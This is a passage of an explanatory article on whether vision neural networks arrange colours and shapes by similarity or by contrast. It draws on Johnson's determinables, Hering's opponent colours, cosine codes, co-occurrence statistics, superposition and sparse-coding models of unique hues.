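# How neural networks organise colours and shapes: grouping by similarity and by contrast

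## What it means to group colours or shapes by similarity or by contrast

An artificial neural network for vision takes in an image as a grid of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many units called neurons, and each neuron outputs one number for the image or for a patch of it. The list of numbers a layer produces for an input is called its activation vector. A layer with 512 neurons produces a vector with 512 entries, which can be treated as an arrow in a 512-dimensional space. A red patch produces one arrow and an orange patch produces another, and researchers can measure the angle between them. Repeating this for many colours or shapes shows where each one lies relative to the rest.

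A neural network may arrange colours or shapes by similarity or by contrast. In a similarity structure, values that are more alike have closer vectors, so orange lies near red because the two look alike. In a contrast structure, the positions depend on how values oppose or exclude one another. Red would sit where it does because it is the opposite of green, or because a red patch cannot also be green. A network could also have both structures, or neither. It is not obvious whether the two descriptions conflict, and this question is much older than neural networks.

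### Johnson's question

In *Logic, Part I* (1921), the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson compared the sentences "Red is a colour" and "Plato is a man". Both seem to put a single thing into a class. Plato belongs in his class because he shares an attribute, being human, with its other members. But Johnson held that red, yellow and green share no attribute that makes them all colours.

Johnson introduced two terms that philosophers still use. A determinable is a general property such as colour or shape, and its determinates are specific values of that property, such as red or circular. He held that colours are united by "the special kind of difference which distinguishes one colour from another". Red and blue can be compared, so they differ in a fuller sense than red and circular, which are merely not the same thing, a relation he called otherness.

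This answer is appealing partly because red can't be defined in the way a square can. A square is a polygon with four equal sides and equal angles, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinates vs. Determinables* explains, there is no similar feature to add to "colour" to get "red". The only thing that distinguishes red from the other colours seems to be redness itself.

The rival view is that colours belong together because they resemble one another. The philosopher Olivier Massin argues for it in *Determinables and Brute Similarities*, starting from the same failure. Suppose each colour consisted of a shared part, which makes it a colour, and a distinctive part, which makes it that particular colour. The distinctive parts would have to be completely unlike one another. Otherwise they too would split into shared and distinctive parts, and so on without end. But if they were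 completely unlike, any two colours would have exactly the same thing in common, and we could not explain why green is more like yellow than like red. Massin concludes that colours are alike and unlike in one and the same respect, just as a single distance tells us both how near two things are and how far apart they are. On his reading, what Johnson called difference is imperfect likeness, and what he called otherness is the absence of any likeness.

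The logician Arthur Prior and the philosopher David Sanford disagree with this reading. Both took Johnson's "difference" to mean incompatibility, in the sense that nothing can be red and blue all over. Prior also thought that Johnson had given up too early on finding a shared feature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates*, he argued that red and blue do share one, because each characterises an object in respect of its colour.

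Johnson's own text does not settle the question. He remarks that red differs more from yellow than from orange. Sanford, in his encyclopedia entry, restates this as red being more similar to orange than to yellow. Ranking colours by difference therefore also ranks them by similarity, which is hard to reconcile with Johnson's refusal to group colours by resemblance.

The same point matters when measuring a neural network. If "contrast" means only a large difference, then grouping by contrast and grouping by similarity are the same arrangement, and no experiment could favour either. They can be distinguished only if contrast means something that degrees of similarity don't capture. The two candidates are exclusion and opposition, which people often confuse.

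### Likeness, exclusion and opposition

Likeness comes in degrees and puts values in an order. Orange lies between red and yellow, and Johnson used the word "betweenness" for this.

Exclusion is the fact that one thing cannot have two determinates of the same determinable at the same place and time. A flag can be red and blue only because it has a red part and a blue part. Exclusion has no degrees and does not depend on how alike the values are. For example, a common naming scheme divides the colour space of the Munsell system, a standard atlas of surface colours, into 267 named blocks. Pale yellow and greyish yellow are neighbours in this scheme and are about as alike as two colours can be without overlapping. Pale yellow excludes greyish yellow just as fully as it excludes deep blue, which is about as unlike it as a colour can be. We therefore cannot work out which values should lie near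 which just from knowing that they exclude one another.

Exclusion also doesn't require sharp boundaries. The philosopher Stephan Körner pointed out in 1959 that blue and green exclude each other, even though some borderline things could be counted as either. He linked red to green through a chain of such neighbours: red, orange, yellow, yellowish green, green.

It is also unclear how far exclusion extends beyond colour. A piano can play middle C and the A above it at the same time, and lemonade is both sweet and sour. Massin denies that all determinates of a determinable are incompatible. Colours exclude one another more clearly than these other qualities do, so colour may be a bad guide to them.

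Two colours can exclude each other without being opposites. A patch that is red all over cannot also be orange or green, but people call only green the opposite of red. This is plausibly because orange still looks reddish, whereas no colour seems to look reddish and greenish at the same time. Opponent coding captures this relation with a single signed number that runs from green at the negative end to red at the positive end, with zero for a colour that is neither reddish nor greenish.

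Johnson called red, green and yellow "opponent" to one another, which can mislead here because the word in that sense applies to every pair of colours. Massin distinguishes opposition from incompatibility, and notes that when writers on colour say the primary colours oppose each other in a way that other colours do not, they cannot mean incompatibility, because the other colours are incompatible too.

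"Contrast" also has three uses unrelated to the one here. Vision scientists use it for the difference in light or colour between neighbouring regions of an image. In machine learning, a network given contrastive training learns to give matching inputs close vectors and mismatched inputs distant ones, but it may or may not develop a contrast structure for colour. The psychologist Amos Tversky's contrast model (1977) is a theory of similarity that scores two things by the features they share, minus a weighted count of the features that only one of them has.

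### Whether shapes have opposites

Johnson treated shape, like colour, as a determinable, with triangular, square and octagonal among its values. But shape fits the pattern less well, because squares and circles can be defined by combining other properties. Massin calls it controversial whether shapes are determinates rather than species of a genus, as dogs are a species of animal.

Like colours, shapes can exclude one another. For example, no outline is both square and circular. Shapes can also be more or less alike, as an octagon is more like a circle than a triangle is. But shapes mostly don't have opposites, and no shape is the opposite of a square in the way that green is the opposite of red.

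Single aspects of shape can have opposites, and the best example is convex and concave. For someone walking anticlockwise round the edge of an object, the path bends left on a convex stretch, right on a concave stretch, and not at all on a straight one. The rate of bending, or curvature, is therefore a signed quantity with a natural zero, which is all that opponent coding requires. But curvature describes a stretch of edge rather than a whole shape, since a crescent has both convex and concave stretches. Its sign also depends on which side counts as the object. The edge of a bite taken from a biscuit is concave for the biscuit and convex for the missing piece.

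Pointed and round are two ends of a scale that, unlike the one between red and green, has no zero in the middle. The scale runs from concentrated to even turning. Walking once around any simple closed outline means turning through 360 degrees in total. A triangle packs all the turning into three corners, while a circle spreads it evenly. A square with softened corners looks somewhat pointed and somewhat round, whereas it seems impossible for a colour to look both red and green. If a network gives pointed and round shapes opposite signs, the opposition comes more from how the network encodes the shapes than from the shapes themselves.

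### Hue, saturation and Hering's pairs

Johnson observed that a colour varies in three ways. Hue distinguishes red from yellow or blue. Saturation is how vivid a colour is, or how far it is from grey (colour scientists often use a related measure, chroma). Lightness, which Johnson called brightness, is how light or dark it is. Lightness can exist without hue, as in a black-and-white photograph, but no colour has a hue without some degree of lightness.

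Hues form a closed loop, the hue circle, which runs from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. The wavelengths of light, by contrast, run along a line from short to long. According to *Spaces in the Brain*, the colour circle has no counterpart in the physiology of the senses either. The possible responses of the eye's three receptor types fill a cube, whereas colours as people experience them fill something like a double cone, with white and black at its tips.

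Each hue on a colour circle has another directly across from it, which suggests that hues have opposites. The nineteenth-century physiologist Ewald Hering went much further, claiming that people see every colour in terms of three opposed pairs: red against green, blue against yellow, and black against white. *Geometry of color perception. Part 2* quotes D. H. Krantz's description of the effect. As more green light is added to a reddish light, the redness shrinks, disappears and gives way to greenness. At the point where the redness disappears, the colour may look yellowish, bluish or colourless, but neither reddish nor greenish. Hering's followers call a red with no trace of yellow or blue a unique hue, and they use the same term for the purest yellow, green and blue. On this view, orange and purple are mixtures in appearance.

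Hering's theory of opposed colours has persuaded many people as a description of how colours look, but it has problems as an account of the brain. Physiologists have found opponent signals in the eye, but these do not match Hering's opposed pairs. The eye has three types of cone, the receptors for colour, most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths, and cells behind them compute differences between their responses. One channel compares long with medium, and scientists loosely call it "red-green". The other compares short with the other two, and is loosely called "blue-yellow". *Temporal Evolution of Color Representations Measured with Magnetoencephalography* notes that lights which drive just one of these channels do not look like unique hues (pure red, green, blue or yellow). *Unique yellow shifts for small and brief stimuli in the central retina* reports that, in a colour space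 built from the two channels, pure yellow lies between the axes, at roughly 310 degrees.

Much of the classical support for opponent colour coding came from hue cancellation, a 1950s experiment in which observers added a coloured light to a test light until some hue vanished. The amount needed, plotted across the spectrum, gave a red-green curve and a yellow-blue curve. Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and Malo (2023), in *Psychophysics of Artificial Neural Networks Questions Classical Hue Cancellation Experiments*, gave the task to an artificial network whose output is identical to its input. A computer searched for the amounts of four cancelling lights that would make each test light match grey. The curves came out much like the human ones whether the input was in camera-style RGB values, cone responses or an opponent format. When the researchers moved the four lights away from the classical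 wavelengths, the resemblance faded. The choice of lights, together with the receptors, had produced the opponent pattern, so the curves carried no information about the coding further inside, and tests of other vision models could mislead in the same way.

Afterimages, the other textbook demonstration, also fail to match Hering's pairs. Witzel (2025), in *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages*, had 31 people stare at a coloured area and then pick the colour that best matched the afterimage. Going by people's names for the colours, red left a blue afterimage, yellow a purple one, green a pink one and blue a brown one. Hering's pairs would make red's afterimage green, so which colour counts as the opposite of red depends on the test used. A model in which each cone type loses sensitivity in proportion to its exposure predicted the results closely. Across the eight colours tested, the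 afterimages' predicted deviations from the cone-opponent hues correlated at 0.98 with the measured ones.

Studies of the cortex have not settled whether Hering's opponent scheme has a neural basis. Ambati, Narhi-Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the neural representations of color appearance*, scanned ten people who rated the redness, yellowness, greenness or blueness of eight hues. In and around hV4, a visual area that responds to colour, similar hues gave similar patterns of activity whatever the task. Patterns resembling Hering's opponent scheme appeared in frontal and parietal areas, but they depended on which rating people were giving. Because the ratings used Hering's own terms, the rating task may have produced some of that pattern. Li, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Cone opponent functional domains in primary visual cortex*, argue that patches of early visual cortex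 do combine the cone-opponent signals into mechanisms for colour appearance.

Support for the idea of four unique hues has also weakened. *Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex* cites evidence that these hues are no more salient than others and that their location varies between people and between language groups. Conway, Malik-Moraleda and Gibson (2022), in *Hering's opponent-colors theory fails a key test in a non-Western culture*, report that the theory failed a test outside the populations that supplied most of the evidence for it. The philosopher Valtteri Arstila examined the reasons his colleagues give for dividing hues into unique and mixed ones and found none of them justified. Some researchers instead look for the origin of the four hues in the statistics of natural images.

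Red and green are not opposites in the wiring of every colour-seeing brain, so if a vision model represents them as opposites, that needs its own explanation. We can't just assume that training produced the same arrangement as evolution.

### Three codes in numbers

The usual measure of how two activation vectors relate is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors a and b it is

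cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the length of a. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and -1 for opposite directions. Researchers apply the same measure to concept vectors, which are directions that they take to stand for one value, such as the average activation over many red images.

A network with two neurons can represent a hue at angle h on the hue circle as the vector (cos h, sin h). The cosine similarity between hues at h and k is then cos(h - k), which depends only on the angle between them. It is 0.5 for hues 60 degrees apart, -0.5 for hues 120 degrees apart, and -1 for hues on opposite sides of the circle. This code therefore represents some hues as opposites, even though it was built only from similarity.

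If each colour has its own neuron, which outputs 1 for that colour and 0 for every other, then any two different colours have a cosine similarity of 0, so red is exactly as far from orange as from green.

A third code has opposition built in from the start. One neuron runs from red (+1) to green (-1), and another from yellow (+1) to blue (-1). Red is (1, 0), yellow (0, 1), green (-1, 0) and blue (0, -1). Orange, halfway between red and yellow, is (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length 1. Its cosine with red is 0.71 and its cosine with green is -0.71. These colours lie on the same circle as before, with red at 0 degrees and yellow at 90, because the two neurons' values are cos h and sin h.

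| Angle between two hues | Circular code | One neuron per colour | Two signed axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 120° | -0.5 | 0 | -0.5 |
| 180° | -1 | 0 | -1 |

The columns for the circular code and the signed axes agree at every angle, so it is impossible to tell from the cosines which code came from likeness and which from opposition. Nor can the cosines show that the axes run from red to green and from yellow to blue. If both axes are turned by 45 degrees, so that one neuron sets orange against cyan and the other sets lime against purple, every cosine stays the same. Finding the axes requires looking at what the individual neurons respond to.

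The cosine between two properties does not always show whether they exclude each other. If the network with one neuron per colour also has one neuron per shape, red and blue have a cosine of 0, and so do red and square. The angles therefore do not capture Johnson's distinction between difference and mere otherness. The distinction still appears in which neurons are active together, because the neurons for red and square can both be on for a single object, while those for red and blue never are. A cosine of 0 is also ambiguous in the circular code, where red is at a right angle to yellow and would also be at a right angle to any shape that had separate neurons. In that code, the colours are identifiable as a family because their cosines range from 1 to -1, whereas the cosines between red and the various shapes are all 0.

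A network can also represent two colours as opposites without giving them a negative cosine. Many artificial neurons cannot output values below zero, so a network might split each signed axis in two, with separate neurons for redness, greenness, yellowness and blueness. Red and orange would still have a cosine of 0.71, but red and green would now have a cosine of 0, the same as red and yellow. Human colour vision may be partly like this. *Asymmetries in hue percepts and early cortical color coding* cites several studies in which the two ends of an opponent axis varied independently, which should not happen if they are two ends of one quantity. It is also possible to infer opposition wrongly, because subtracting the average vector before taking cosines, a common step, can turn positive or zero cosines negative.

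Real measurements also show this overlap. Goddard and Mullen recorded magnetic signals from the brains of eight people as they looked at 14 hues, each at three levels of luminance. They compared the resulting layout with three predictions, based respectively on cone responses, how different the colours look, and the names people gave them. All three correlated significantly with the data. The researchers could separate them only by measuring how much of the pattern each accounted for on its own, and how that share changed in the moments after a colour appeared.

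A vision model's red and green vectors can point away from each other even if the network has learned only similarity, and they can be at right angles even if the network uses an opponent code split over two neurons. Cosines can rule out a code with one neuron per colour, but distinguishing similarity from opposition requires a case where the two predict different values. The hue circle provides such a case. A signed red-green axis places red and green exactly half a turn apart by construction, whereas colour scientists who space hues by judged similarity do not generally find them exactly that far apart.

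## What theory predicts a network should learn

Training determines a network's colour vectors, so in principle we can predict their arrangement from the training data and the training goal. Researchers have done this for simplified networks and codes, and their predictions depend on their assumptions. If a network is trained to predict which things appear together, colours that often share a scene get close vectors. If a network has fewer dimensions than features to store, two features that rarely occur together may become opposite ends of one axis. If each colour must be encoded with as few active units as possible, the statistics of natural scenes can produce units for red, green, blue and yellow, with the red and green units never active together.

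### Colours that appear together

Suppose a network gets contrastive training, and the matching inputs, which should end up with close vectors, are colours at neighbouring points of a photograph. Let P(a, b) be the probability of drawing colours a and b as neighbours, and P(a) and P(b) the probabilities of drawing each on its own. Their pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

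The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of two colours is zero when they are neighbours as often as expected by chance, positive when they are neighbours more often, and negative when less often. For example, if red and orange each cover a tenth of all pixels, 1% of neighbouring pairs would be red with orange by chance. If 3% actually are, the PMI is log 3, or about 1.1. If green is equally common but only 0.5% of pairs are red with green, the PMI is log 0.5, or about -0.7.

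Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show how this quantity gets into a network's vectors. During training the network receives a pair and has to judge whether it is a real pair of neighbours or two colours drawn independently. The best possible judgement uses the odds, which are P(a, b) divided by P(a)P(b), times the ratio of real to independent pairs in the training set. If the network computes the logarithm of these odds as the inner product of its two vectors, f(a) and f(b), then perfect training gives

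f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c,

where c is the logarithm of that ratio. This requires a table of PMI values that some set of vectors can reproduce, which Huh and colleagues prove for sufficiently smooth distributions. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg had found a similar link for word vectors in 2014.

The constant c makes opposites hard to identify because it affects whether an inner product is negative. With equal numbers of real and independent pairs, c is zero, and red and green in the example have an inner product of -0.7, so their vectors are more than a right angle apart. With nine real pairs to each independent one, c is about 2.2, and the same two colours have an inner product of 1.5. *Generative Representation Learning for Scalable Latent Tokenization* (2026) notes that InfoNCE, a common form of contrastive training that compares one match with many mismatches, does not determine the constant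 at all. The theory therefore predicts which colour pairs have larger inner products than others, but not which pairs have negative ones.

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colour using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They sampled 300,000 pixel colours that lay within four pixels of one another and sorted them into bins. They treated the bins as bare labels, so the closeness of two colours' RGB values could not influence the result. They computed a table of PMI values from the co-occurrence counts, then used multidimensional scaling to place the colours in three dimensions so that pairs with high PMI lay close together. After rotation, rescaling and mirroring, the layout looked roughly like CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal numerical steps look about equally large to people. Two language models' vectors for twenty colour words gave a similar layout.

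The image half of this experiment used only counts, with no vision network, and the evidence is a visual comparison of layouts. Four pixels is a very short distance, so most pairs presumably lie on a single surface, where colour changes gradually with the shading, and colours often found together are mostly alike. The experiment shows that a learner could recover similarity from co-occurrence, but not what would happen if the two didn't match.

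A network trained on co-occurrence may form a perceptual arrangement of colours and then lose it in later layers. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that agreement with CIELAB peaks in the middle layers and collapses in deeper ones, where the network is closer to predicting the next word. Agreement was also higher for descriptions containing a basic colour term.

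### Why co-occurrence can produce a hue circle

PMI gives a number for each pair of colours, but not an overall shape. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive the shape for items on a closed loop, such as the months of the year. They assume that how often two items occur together depends only on the distance between them around the loop. January and February would then occur together as often as June and July.

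Under this assumption they prove that the principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most, come in pairs of waves. For an item at angle h, the vector is proportional to

(A₁ cos h, A₁ sin h, A₂ cos 2h, A₂ sin 2h, ...).

Karkada and colleagues measured co-occurrence that falls off exponentially with distance. In that case, the amplitudes A₁, A₂ and so on shrink as the waves get faster. The first pair alone gives a circle, the same as the two-neuron code (cos h, sin h) described earlier, and the later pairs add ripples to it. They tested the theory on months, years and places and found good agreement in word vectors and large language models. They list the colour wheel as another case the theory should cover. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including those of musical chords.

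If colours behave this way, two hues half a turn apart have a cosine of -1 when only the first pair of waves is kept. If the second pair is kept too, and carries a quarter as much variance as the first, the cosine is (-1 + 0.25) / (1 + 0.25), or -0.6. How strongly two hues seem to oppose each other therefore depends partly on how many components a researcher keeps. Both figures assume that the researcher has subtracted the average vector.

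Word vectors can arrange the months in a circle without data on which months appear together. Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another from a table built on Wikipedia, and word vectors of 1,000 dimensions still formed the circle. (They left out "May", which is ambiguous.) Words such as "ski" and "beach" indicate the season, so months that appear with the same words get similar vectors. Two colours could likewise get similar vectors because both appear beside the same third colour.

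Symmetry is a less safe assumption for colours than for months. It implies that no hue is special, but photographs of natural scenes contain a lot of blue sky and green foliage.

A loop can also arise without symmetry. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) make the weaker assumption that each value of a property, such as each hue, has one direction, which changes continuously with the value. As the property varies, the vectors trace out a curve or surface, called a manifold. A circle of hues must therefore give a closed loop of vectors, though the loop may bend through many dimensions.

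Their main theorem is that the length of any path along the loop is proportional to the distance travelled in hue. Suppose that all the vectors have length 1, and that for nearby hues a distance d apart, the cosine between their vectors is g(d²), where g is a smooth function that starts at 1 and falls. The squared straight-line distance between the vectors is 2 minus twice the cosine, or about -2g′(0)d² for small d. A small step in hue therefore moves the vector by about d times the constant √(-2g′(0)), and adding up many small steps gives the theorem. In the two-neuron circular code, the constant is exactly 1.

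This result applies only to neighbouring hues and does not determine the angle between distant ones. A loop can keep all its local distances while bending so that red and green point in opposite directions, at right angles, or closer together than that. Modell and colleagues suggest that the loop bends because occupying more dimensions lets the next layer compute more functions of hue with a weighted sum.

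They also tested English colour names, using a text-embedding model from OpenAI. After they reduced the vectors to three principal components, the names formed a rough loop in hue order. They had already removed greyish and very bright colours, names that did not obviously refer to a colour, and some outliers, which must have made the loop easier to see. They call the match between distance along the loop and distance in hue only weakly plausible for colours. For dates of the year, the same comparison gave a correlation of 0.97.

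### Rare features as opposites

A network can also represent two things as opposites to save space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to store more features than they had dimensions, which is what superposition means. Each network takes a list of feature values x, compresses it into a shorter list Wx, and rebuilds the original as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

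Here W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of constants. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′. The features are sparse, meaning each is zero most of the time.

In an example with two features and a single dimension, the weights are 1 and -1 and b is zero. One feature raises the stored number and the other lowers it.

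| Input | Stored number | Before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, -1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | -1 | (-1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.5 | (0.5, -0.5) | (0.5, 0) |

When only one feature is present, the network recovers it exactly, because ReLU sets the incorrect negative value for the other to zero. When both are fully present, they cancel, and the network gives the same output as for an empty input. Without ReLU, the network would get even the one-feature case wrong.

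How well a network can store two features as opposite directions in one dimension depends on how often they occur together. If each is present in 5% of inputs, independently, this code causes errors on 0.25% of inputs, whereas giving the dimension to one feature and dropping the other causes errors on 5%. If the features never occur together, the code causes no errors. In the experiments, when features occurred often, networks dropped the less important ones. As features became rarer, networks stored them in opposite pairs, and then in more crowded shapes such as pentagons. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the setup and measured cosines of -0.9998 and -0.9999 between paired features.

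Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on two pairs of features, where only one feature in each pair could be active at a time. Given two dimensions, the networks placed the features of each pair in opposite directions. Red and green never occupy the same point of an image, so a network could place them in opposite directions too.

Red and green don't occur together, but neither do red and orange. A network that represents red, green, yellow and blue in two dimensions can divide them into opposite pairs in three ways, only one of which pairs red with green and yellow with blue. If all that matters is that no two colours occur together, all three work equally well. A colour could also be paired with something that isn't a colour. "Red" and "dog's snout" could share an axis if both were rare enough. Likewise, "square" and "circular" could have opposite vectors although neither shape is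 the opposite of the other. Finding two values at opposite ends of an axis is therefore poor evidence that the network treats them as related.

Retraining a network can help show whether a pairing is accidental or meaningful. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes such a test on small classification networks, using ten networks to compare 45 pairs of runs in each condition. When the input features were uncorrelated, the cosines between particular classes correlated only weakly across runs, at about 0.17. When all the features were correlated, that agreement rose to between 0.80 and 0.92. If many separately trained vision models all set red against green, exclusion alone would be an unlikely explanation, because it gives no reason to pair red with green rather than orange.

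These small networks show that a shortage of dimensions alone can produce a contrast structure. But none of them was given images, and researchers disagree about how much real networks rely on superposition.

### When features are correlated

Colours in photographs are correlated, which changes the prediction. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, features that always occurred together usually got vectors at right angles, so they did not interfere with each other. When there were too few dimensions for that, their vectors pointed in similar directions.

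Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that the number of dimensions in a network can determine how it arranges correlated features. They trained the same kind of network on twelve artificial features whose correlations ran around a ring, much as those of twelve hues might, varying only the number of dimensions. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs. With twelve, enough for one dimension each, they were all at right angles, which is something like having one neuron per colour.

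The circle works because overlap between correlated features can help the network. When the network rebuilds the value of one feature, every other active feature contributes to the result, weighted by the inner product of the two features' vectors. If the two features usually occur together, that contribution is often correct. In a network that Prieto and colleagues trained on the 10,000 most frequent words of a Wikipedia corpus, "December" helped rebuild "Christmas", and the months formed a circle. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls this overlap structural, because it reflects structure in the data, and distinguishes it from incidental overlap.

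Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, also favours the circle. Storing twelve features separately, or in opposite pairs, requires a total squared weight of about twelve, while projecting them onto a circle in two dimensions requires only two. Large vision models usually have thousands of dimensions but also many features to store, so it is hard to predict whether colours will form a circle. In the Wikipedia network, the months lost their circle as dimensions increased, while the Roman numerals were still in order.

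Ordered arrangements can also arise without correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to say in which direction one American city lay from another. No two cities were correlated in the data, but the network still learned a map. When the researchers kept only the part of the vectors that encoded the two coordinates, accuracy stayed at 93%. When they removed that part, it fell to 22%. They call features like these coordinates value-coding, as opposed to presence-coding features, which only indicate whether something is there.

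A vision model could learn a genuine red-green axis if its task required it to compare how reddish or greenish two patches were. A signed quantity would be useful for that task however often the two colours appeared together. Ordinary training on object names doesn't obviously require such comparisons.

### Unique hues from the colours of natural scenes

None of the theories described so far singles out red, green, blue and yellow. Belsten, Frady and Olshausen derive these four hues from image statistics in *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026). Their model is the most direct attempt to explain why a learned code might contain Hering's pairs, although it is not a vision network.

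They began with 503 natural images from five datasets and simulated the responses of the eye's long-, medium- and short-wavelength cones (L, M and S) to more than 225 million pixels. They left out images containing man-made objects because people choose the colours of those objects, and their choices may reflect their own perceptual biases. Each pixel became a point in a three-dimensional space with one axis per cone type.

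Next the researchers removed the correlations between the cone responses. The principal components of these responses were the sum of all three (roughly, brightness), a comparison of S with L and M, and a comparison of L with M. The two comparisons match the cone-opponent channels in the eye. Brightness varied more than ten times as much as either comparison, so the researchers rescaled the axes to equal variance. After that, variances and correlations no longer distinguished one direction from another. If the colours had followed a bell-shaped distribution, the cloud of points would have been a ball, the same in every direction.

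The cloud of colours had long tails, with vivid colours rare but much more common than in a bell curve with the same variance. Excess kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that is zero for a bell curve, was 27.0 along the L-M axis, 4.3 along the S axis and -0.6 for brightness. The L-M axis also had more extreme values on its reddish side than on the other.

To describe these tails the researchers used sparse coding. The code approximates each point x as a sum of basis vectors a₁, a₂ and so on, all of length 1, each multiplied by an activity s₁, s₂ and so on that can't be negative. For each pixel, it finds the activities that minimise

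E = ½ |x - Σ sᵢaᵢ|² + λ Σ sᵢ.

The first term is the approximation error. The second is a penalty on total activity, weighted by the constant λ. If the basis vectors, each scaled by its activity, are laid end to end from grey to the pixel's colour, the total activity is the length of that path. Learning shortens these paths on average by turning the basis vectors towards the long tails.

Belsten and colleagues ran the model with four to eight basis vectors. With five, the vectors pointed to black, white, red, a yellowish green and blue. With six, the new vector pointed to green and the yellowish-green one shifted towards yellow, so the set became red, green, blue, yellow, black and white. This set gave lower error and activity than either a set aligned with the cone-opponent axes or one built on teal, lime, orange and purple. Rotating it around the hue circle also made it less efficient.

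### Why the red and green units exclude each other

In the six-vector model, the red and green units were hardly ever active for the same pixel, and the same was true of blue and yellow, and of black and white. This does not follow from the vectors' directions, because the red and green vectors are not exactly opposite. In a simplified example of the mechanism, red is at 0 degrees, yellow at 60 and green at 120, and the input is a pure yellow of strength 1.

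A rectified linear projection takes the inner product of the input with each vector and sets negative results to zero. For a yellow input, the yellow unit outputs 1, while the red and green units each output cos 60°, or 0.5. The red and green units are therefore both active for a colour that looks neither red nor green.

Sparse inference favours the shortest path to a point. One unit of red plus one of green lands exactly on yellow, but that path has length 2, while the yellow vector alone gets there with length 1. The researchers' algorithm reaches this result by making units compete. Each unit receives the inner product of its vector with the input, minus every other unit's activity multiplied by the overlap between their vectors, and it stays inactive unless the total exceeds λ. With λ at 0.1, the yellow unit settles at 0.9. The red and green units each receive 0.5 - 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.05,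 which is below the threshold.

Yellow silences both units here, but they do not silence each other. In this algorithm, units whose vectors are more than a right angle apart excite each other, because the inner product of their vectors is negative. Belsten and colleagues point out this oddity and attribute the exclusion to the penalty on activity.

The researchers also stress that exclusion emerges from the model without anyone imposing it, which is right, but much of it comes from the number of hue vectors. In a ring of equally long vectors around grey, the shortest path to any colour uses only the vectors on either side of it, so non-adjacent hues exclude each other. With three hue vectors every pair is adjacent, so no two hues exclude each other, and in the five-vector model only black and white did. Four hue vectors form exactly two non-adjacent pairs, so teal, lime, orange and purple,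 spread around grey, would also exclude each other in pairs. The natural scenes determine which hues the model uses, but the researchers singled out the six-vector model. With eight vectors, violet joins the ring and the hues no longer pair neatly.

An ordinary vision network also works differently from this code. A typical ReLU layer computes weighted sums and sets the negative ones to zero. Even if its neurons had the six directions as their weights, red and green neurons could both respond to the same yellowish patch. Several layers together might imitate the code's competition between neurons, but the theory doesn't guarantee that training would produce this. Networks also usually learn from photographs containing cars, clothes and signs, which Belsten and colleagues deliberately excluded.

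### Red fruit among green leaves

A point in an image can't be both red and green, but the two colours often appear side by side, as in ripe fruit among leaves. The theories differ on which of these facts should influence the vectors a network learns for red and green.

When a network learns from co-occurrence, the colours it groups together depend on how far apart two points can be and still count as a matching pair. At a distance of zero, no two different colours occur together, so red is as badly matched with orange as with green. At a few pixels, most pairs lie on one surface, so similar colours go together. At the width of a bush, red and green may occur together more often than chance. If the share of red-green pairs in the earlier example rose from 0.5% to 1.5%, their PMI would rise from -0.7 to 0.4. Training on wide regions could then move red and green closer together by association,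 rather than by similarity or contrast, although they look no more alike and a single point still can't be both colours.

Superposition can represent red and green as opposite directions with little loss if the two colours rarely occur in the same activation vector. In an early layer, each vector covers a small patch of the image, and few patches contain both red fruit and green leaves. Vectors in deeper layers cover larger regions, which more often contain both. When the two colours are present at equal strength, their opposite codes cancel, and the vector records neither. We should therefore expect this kind of red-green opposition to weaken in deeper layers, unless the network has other dimensions that record the two colours separately.

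The sparse-coding model does not use information about which pixels are next to each other. Belsten and colleagues treated each pixel as a separate sample, so scrambling the pixels within every image would not change their result.

| Theory | Red and orange | Red and green | What the outcome depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | Close | Far apart, or closer if scenes pair them | The distance at which pairs count as matching |
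| Superposition, exclusion only | Possibly opposite | Possibly opposite, no more likely than red and orange | Spare dimensions and chance |
| Superposition, correlations around a ring | Close if dimensions are very scarce | Roughly opposite if dimensions are very scarce | The number of dimensions and weight decay |
| Sparse coding | Orange activates the red and yellow units | Units not active together | The number of units and the range of colours in the scenes |

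An experimenter could test some of these predictions against each other by rearranging training images so that red and green objects never touch, while keeping the amount of each colour the same. The red and green vectors should move apart if co-occurrence between neighbouring regions determines their positions, but stay where they were if the overall distribution of pixel colours does.

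## Single neurons that respond to colour

Researchers cannot find a network's colour axes from cosines, so they also test how individual neurons respond to colour. Most of this work is on convolutional networks, in which each neuron applies one small filter at every position in the image. The number of opponent neurons researchers find depends on the network's architecture and on the test.

### Measuring a neuron's colour tuning

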